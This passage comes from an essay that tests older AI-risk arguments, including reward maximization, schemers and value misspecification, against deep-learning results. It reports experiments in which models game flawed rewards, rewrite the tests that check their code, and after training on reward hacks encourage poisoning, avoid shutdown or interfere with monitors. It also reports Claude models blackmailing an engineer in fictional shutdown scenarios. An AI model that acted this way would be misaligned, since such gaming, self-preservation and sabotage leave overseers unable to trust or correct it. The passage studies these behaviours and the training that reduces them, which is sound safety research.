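C became less likely, although its reward is ten times A's, because the update uses only the reward that the program received. A planner given the value of each reward would choose C immediately. If C stands for seizing the reward button, a planner like AIXI seizes it, while this program may become less likely to seize it without ever having received the reward for doing so.

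Enough exploration can reverse this. The program still has about a one in five chance of trying C next, and a single try would make C almost certain from then on. C's probability never reaches zero, so the program would eventually try it in a long enough run, but a real training run may end before that happens.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy, but they typically require the agent to keep trying every action. Turner objected that a real-world robot that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself. He also argued that an algorithm that met the conditions of such a theorem would force a person to cross the world for cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough, yet people can decide never to try it.

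Turner accepted that AIXI would seize its reward, but he did not think AIXI was the limiting case of any real system trained by reinforcement. In 2023 he added a note that his essay concerned policy gradient methods without a model of the world. He had also not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. That is a large gap, because a language model has already been trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before its reinforcement training begins.

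### What Bostrom meant

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, made the point more harshly. He quoted Bostrom's statement that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize reward, and called it "nonsense". Bostrom had concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a way to give an AI good goals. Turner observed that reinforcement learning had since become part of learning from human feedback, the best available method for aligning chatbots. He thought the field had lost tens of thousands of hours to the mistake, including thousands of his own, which he had spent proving theorems about power-seeking agents.

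One critic replied that Bostrom had been describing different algorithms. The passage in his book concerns programs that learn an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that estimates how good each position is and chooses moves by their expected reward. DeepMind's Atari network chose its actions the same way. Bostrom also predicted trouble only for agents that modeled the world well enough to think of tampering. These points largely answer the charge that he was talking nonsense, though he could have discussed policy gradient methods, which were already about 20 years old when he wrote.

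Another reply is that the people who design the algorithms keep the methods that collect more reward. If a method gets stuck on action A, somebody will improve its exploration or give it a model of the world so that it can plan. Even if a single update doesn't aim at maximum reward, the researchers do, so the systems they build may come closer to Bostrom's description over time. This is probably the better reply, but it is a forecast about future methods and doesn't show that Turner was wrong about the ones he analysed.

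Critics also pointed out that failing to maximize reward doesn't make an agent safe. One of them compared such an agent to a rocket aimed at the Moon with a faulty navigation system. The fault makes the rocket less likely to reach the Moon, but it doesn't make it likely to reach Mars.

### Counting possible networks

In the same essay, Turner also attacked a more recent theoretical argument about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas an honest AI needs a fairly specific one. Its conclusion is that we should expect training to produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than honest AIs.

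Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom Turner quoted at length, showed that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks. Far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than fit both. By that reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that fails on new examples, as people commonly expected before deep learning. But a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of sums also gets new sums right.

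Evan Hubinger, a defender of the argument, answered that he had meant to count settings of a network's weights rather than functions. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them. The objection removes one reason to expect schemers but doesn't show that they are impossible. It also shows how easily a theorist can go wrong by ignoring a fact that anyone who trains networks knows.

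### Do chatbots refute the older arguments about values?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claimed that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He granted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he thought they had described two separate difficulties: writing down a function that rates outcomes as people would, and getting an AI to care about that function. GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and anyone could get its judgements by asking. Barnett took this as evidence that the first difficulty was smaller than MIRI had said.

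Barnett had some evidence of what MIRI had said. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AIs to fail at that sort of task.

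Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the problem is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 story about a device that grants wishes. Someone asks it to get their mother far from the centre of a burning building, and it may do so by blowing up the building. In a note he added later, Yudkowsky objected that readers were treating the story as a prediction that AIs would not understand people. He wrote that the story was about how much information human values contain, and therefore how much an AI's makers must get it to want.

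Soares gave a similar answer. He had written in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, but denied that their argument had depended on AI being bad at language.

Barnett had already granted most of this, so the two sides partly talked past each other. Soares's more interesting reply was that answering ethical questions as well as a person does isn't enough. He said the hard part was finding concepts that remain good when something very powerful optimizes for them. People can judge familiar situations, but a superintelligence would create unfamiliar ones. He also said that picking the right goal was less than a fifth of the whole problem.

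Some experiments support Soares. Researchers have trained language models against a learned model of human preferences and obtained text that the preference model scored very highly but people rated badly. A judge that is reliable on ordinary text may therefore fail when another system is optimized to exploit its mistakes. Barnett still seems right on the narrower point. Training on human writing produced a usable, though imperfect, judge of outcomes as a by-product, years before anything like superintelligence, and little in MIRI's writing from the 2010s suggests that this would happen.

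### The old arguments in new terms

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) examined how much of the older case holds for deep learning. They wrote that most earlier work had used abstract concepts, especially from classical AI, without grounding them in modern machine learning. Mindermann was not hostile to theory, since he and Armstrong had proved the theorems about inferring the preferences of irrational people.

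Some researchers argued that three problems could arise in an AI trained first on a very large body of data and then on human feedback, as chatbots are.

Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how people assign it. In one experiment, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Ngo and colleagues expected reward hacking to become harder to catch once an AI knows how its training works and which mistakes people overlook. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about such facts.

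Second, a network may learn a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. In a toy game, an agent had to collect keys to open boxes. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it did not need.

An AI with a long-term goal of its own could have a reason to seek power and to behave well until training ends. Behaving well would earn it high reward, which makes people trust it and makes training less likely to change its goal.

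This version doesn't require the AI to want reward. Ngo and colleagues list fixation on the reward mechanism as only one of several goals that training might produce, so most of their argument would still hold if Turner were right. They described their contribution as mainly conceptual and warned that many of their concepts were informal. So the older argument carried over, but only after people who knew the deep learning literature had replaced one of its main premises and looked for evidence for the others.

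### Reward hacking in training

Theorists did well at predicting that reward hacking would occur, which is different from knowing when it would occur or how to prevent it. Researchers have since produced reward hacking deliberately in small experiments.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave language models text versions of nine grid puzzles that Leike, Krakovna, Orseau, Legg and four others had designed in 2017. In five of the puzzles, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, for example, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a circular track with arrows on some squares. It gets its reward for stepping onto an arrow in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping on and off the same arrow.

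Some models did this without any training on the puzzle. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two squares, while a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, by comparing several attempts and reinforcing the better ones. Before training, these models had scored poorly on both measures. After training, the two largest received a reward of about 22 in Boat Race but had a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have given them a hidden score of nearly 50.

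Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying that the models settled on the first behavior that earned a reward and never tried the better policy. Their own figures for Boat Race suggest a simpler explanation, which is that even a model that had tried laps would have had little reason to prefer them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking received a reward of only about 24 for its laps, hardly more than the others received for the loop. In another puzzle, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, so an ideal reward maximizer would take it whenever the supervisor was away. Both cases are failures of the reward, which the puzzles' designers made flawed on purpose.

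The exploration explanation fits a third puzzle much better. Agents on an island must reach a goal without walking into the water, and here the reward is correct. They lose a point for every step, and both the goal and the water end the game. The smaller models learned to walk straight into the water, because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering. They hadn't learned that reaching the goal would earn far more, as with action C in the example above. One run with the largest model did find the goal.

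The example suggests that more exploration should help, but the usual ways of encouraging it failed in ways that nobody could have derived from a theorem about AIXI. Prompting the model to question the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it, and a longer memory of past moves made no difference. A small bonus for randomness changed almost nothing, and one ten times larger made the model incoherent. Crediting individual steps more precisely didn't help either.

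Theory can also get too much credit for foreseeing the hacking itself. Turner noted that in a well-known earlier case, a boat in a video game went round in circles because its training had directly reinforced doing so. This confirms the 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues that rewarding the wrong thing produces the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't confirm Ring and Orseau's account of an agent that thinks of tampering with its reward and then decides to do it. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that agents in a security test had tried to learn how it was scored, which is harder to explain as a habit reinforced by training.

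Experiments on programming tasks also show how the behaviour develops. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a setting in which a model can rewrite the tests that check its code. Nobody prompted the model to cheat. It first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then solved the problems honestly for a while, and finally returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. Researchers who stopped training during the honest phase would have concluded that the problem had gone away. A theory that describes only the best final policy does not cover that phase.

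The same research produced a partial remedy. The experimenters found a pattern in the network's internal activity that indicated a shortcut, and they suppressed the hacking by reducing the reinforcement for attempts that showed this pattern. The remedy required seeing inside the network, and Amodei and Yudkowsky had agreed in 2013 that a great deal depended on whether people could do that with an AI.

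### When cheating spreads

AIXI tries to maximize reward in every situation, so learning to cheat at one task doesn't change its goal in the next. But what a trained language model learns in one setting can change how it behaves in unrelated ones.

Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, tested this by training language models on examples of an assistant that exploited how its answers would be judged. One of the colleagues, Owain Evans, had inferred people's food preferences ten years earlier without using a neural network. According to their summary, *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, the tasks were low-stakes and each example was a single exchange. The trained models went on to cheat at new tasks, and some also encouraged users to poison their husbands or tried to avoid shutdown. Other models learned to cheat without otherwise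 behaving worse. The researchers called the evidence preliminary because the tasks were simple and the models were shown examples of cheating, which a model in ordinary training would have to discover for itself.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (December 2025) describes 8,993 tasks that differ in how much harm a successful hack would do and whether anyone is watching. Training models to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor made them cheat much more on tasks where it was serious. Human checkers found that 88% of the tasks designed to allow cheating worked reliably, but only 64% of those designed to prevent it did, so the results depend mostly on the first group.

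Reinforcement learning has given less consistent results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to cheat this way without becoming badly misaligned. It also summarizes work by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), who trained four open models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, on programming problems. The models reliably learned to cheat. Some then did worse things, such as interfering with a monitor or framing a colleague, but this varied between models and even between runs.

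The early literature contains no clear prediction of this kind of spread, and even now nobody could say from theory alone which of Black's models would show it. Researchers found it by training models on one thing and testing them on another.

### Which safety training carries over

Anthropic's researchers faced the opposite problem of how to make good behaviour spread. In tests using fictional scenarios, their Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mostly to a gap in safety training. The training had consisted largely of conversations and had not covered an AI acting on its own with software tools. They thought that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. The models behaved worse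 when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

They compared several kinds of training data on one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
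| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, and it discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests (second row) hardly helped. The advice in the last row used about a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of close examples and worked as well, even though the user, rather than the model, faced the temptation in the advice conversations. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, the rate went back up to 19%.

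Training on the advice also improved behaviour more outside the three tests, and a model trained this way did best on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Yudkowsky partly foresaw this in 2013, when he warned that good results in tests might not continue elsewhere. But his argument gave no reason to expect that teaching an AI to advise other people would work better than showing it how to behave.

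In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't mention blackmail. In a smaller model, similar improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. This somewhat supports Collier's suggestion that learning from human writing might make AIs safer, although human writing also seems to have supplied the bad examples.

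The co-authors included Leike, who had once studied AIXI's priors, and Olah, so some people from the earlier period were now doing this sort of work directly. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledged that most of their experiments used small or medium-sized models and that their tests covered only a few kinds of misbehaviour. They couldn't fully explain why documents taught the principles better than conversations did, and they did not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that.
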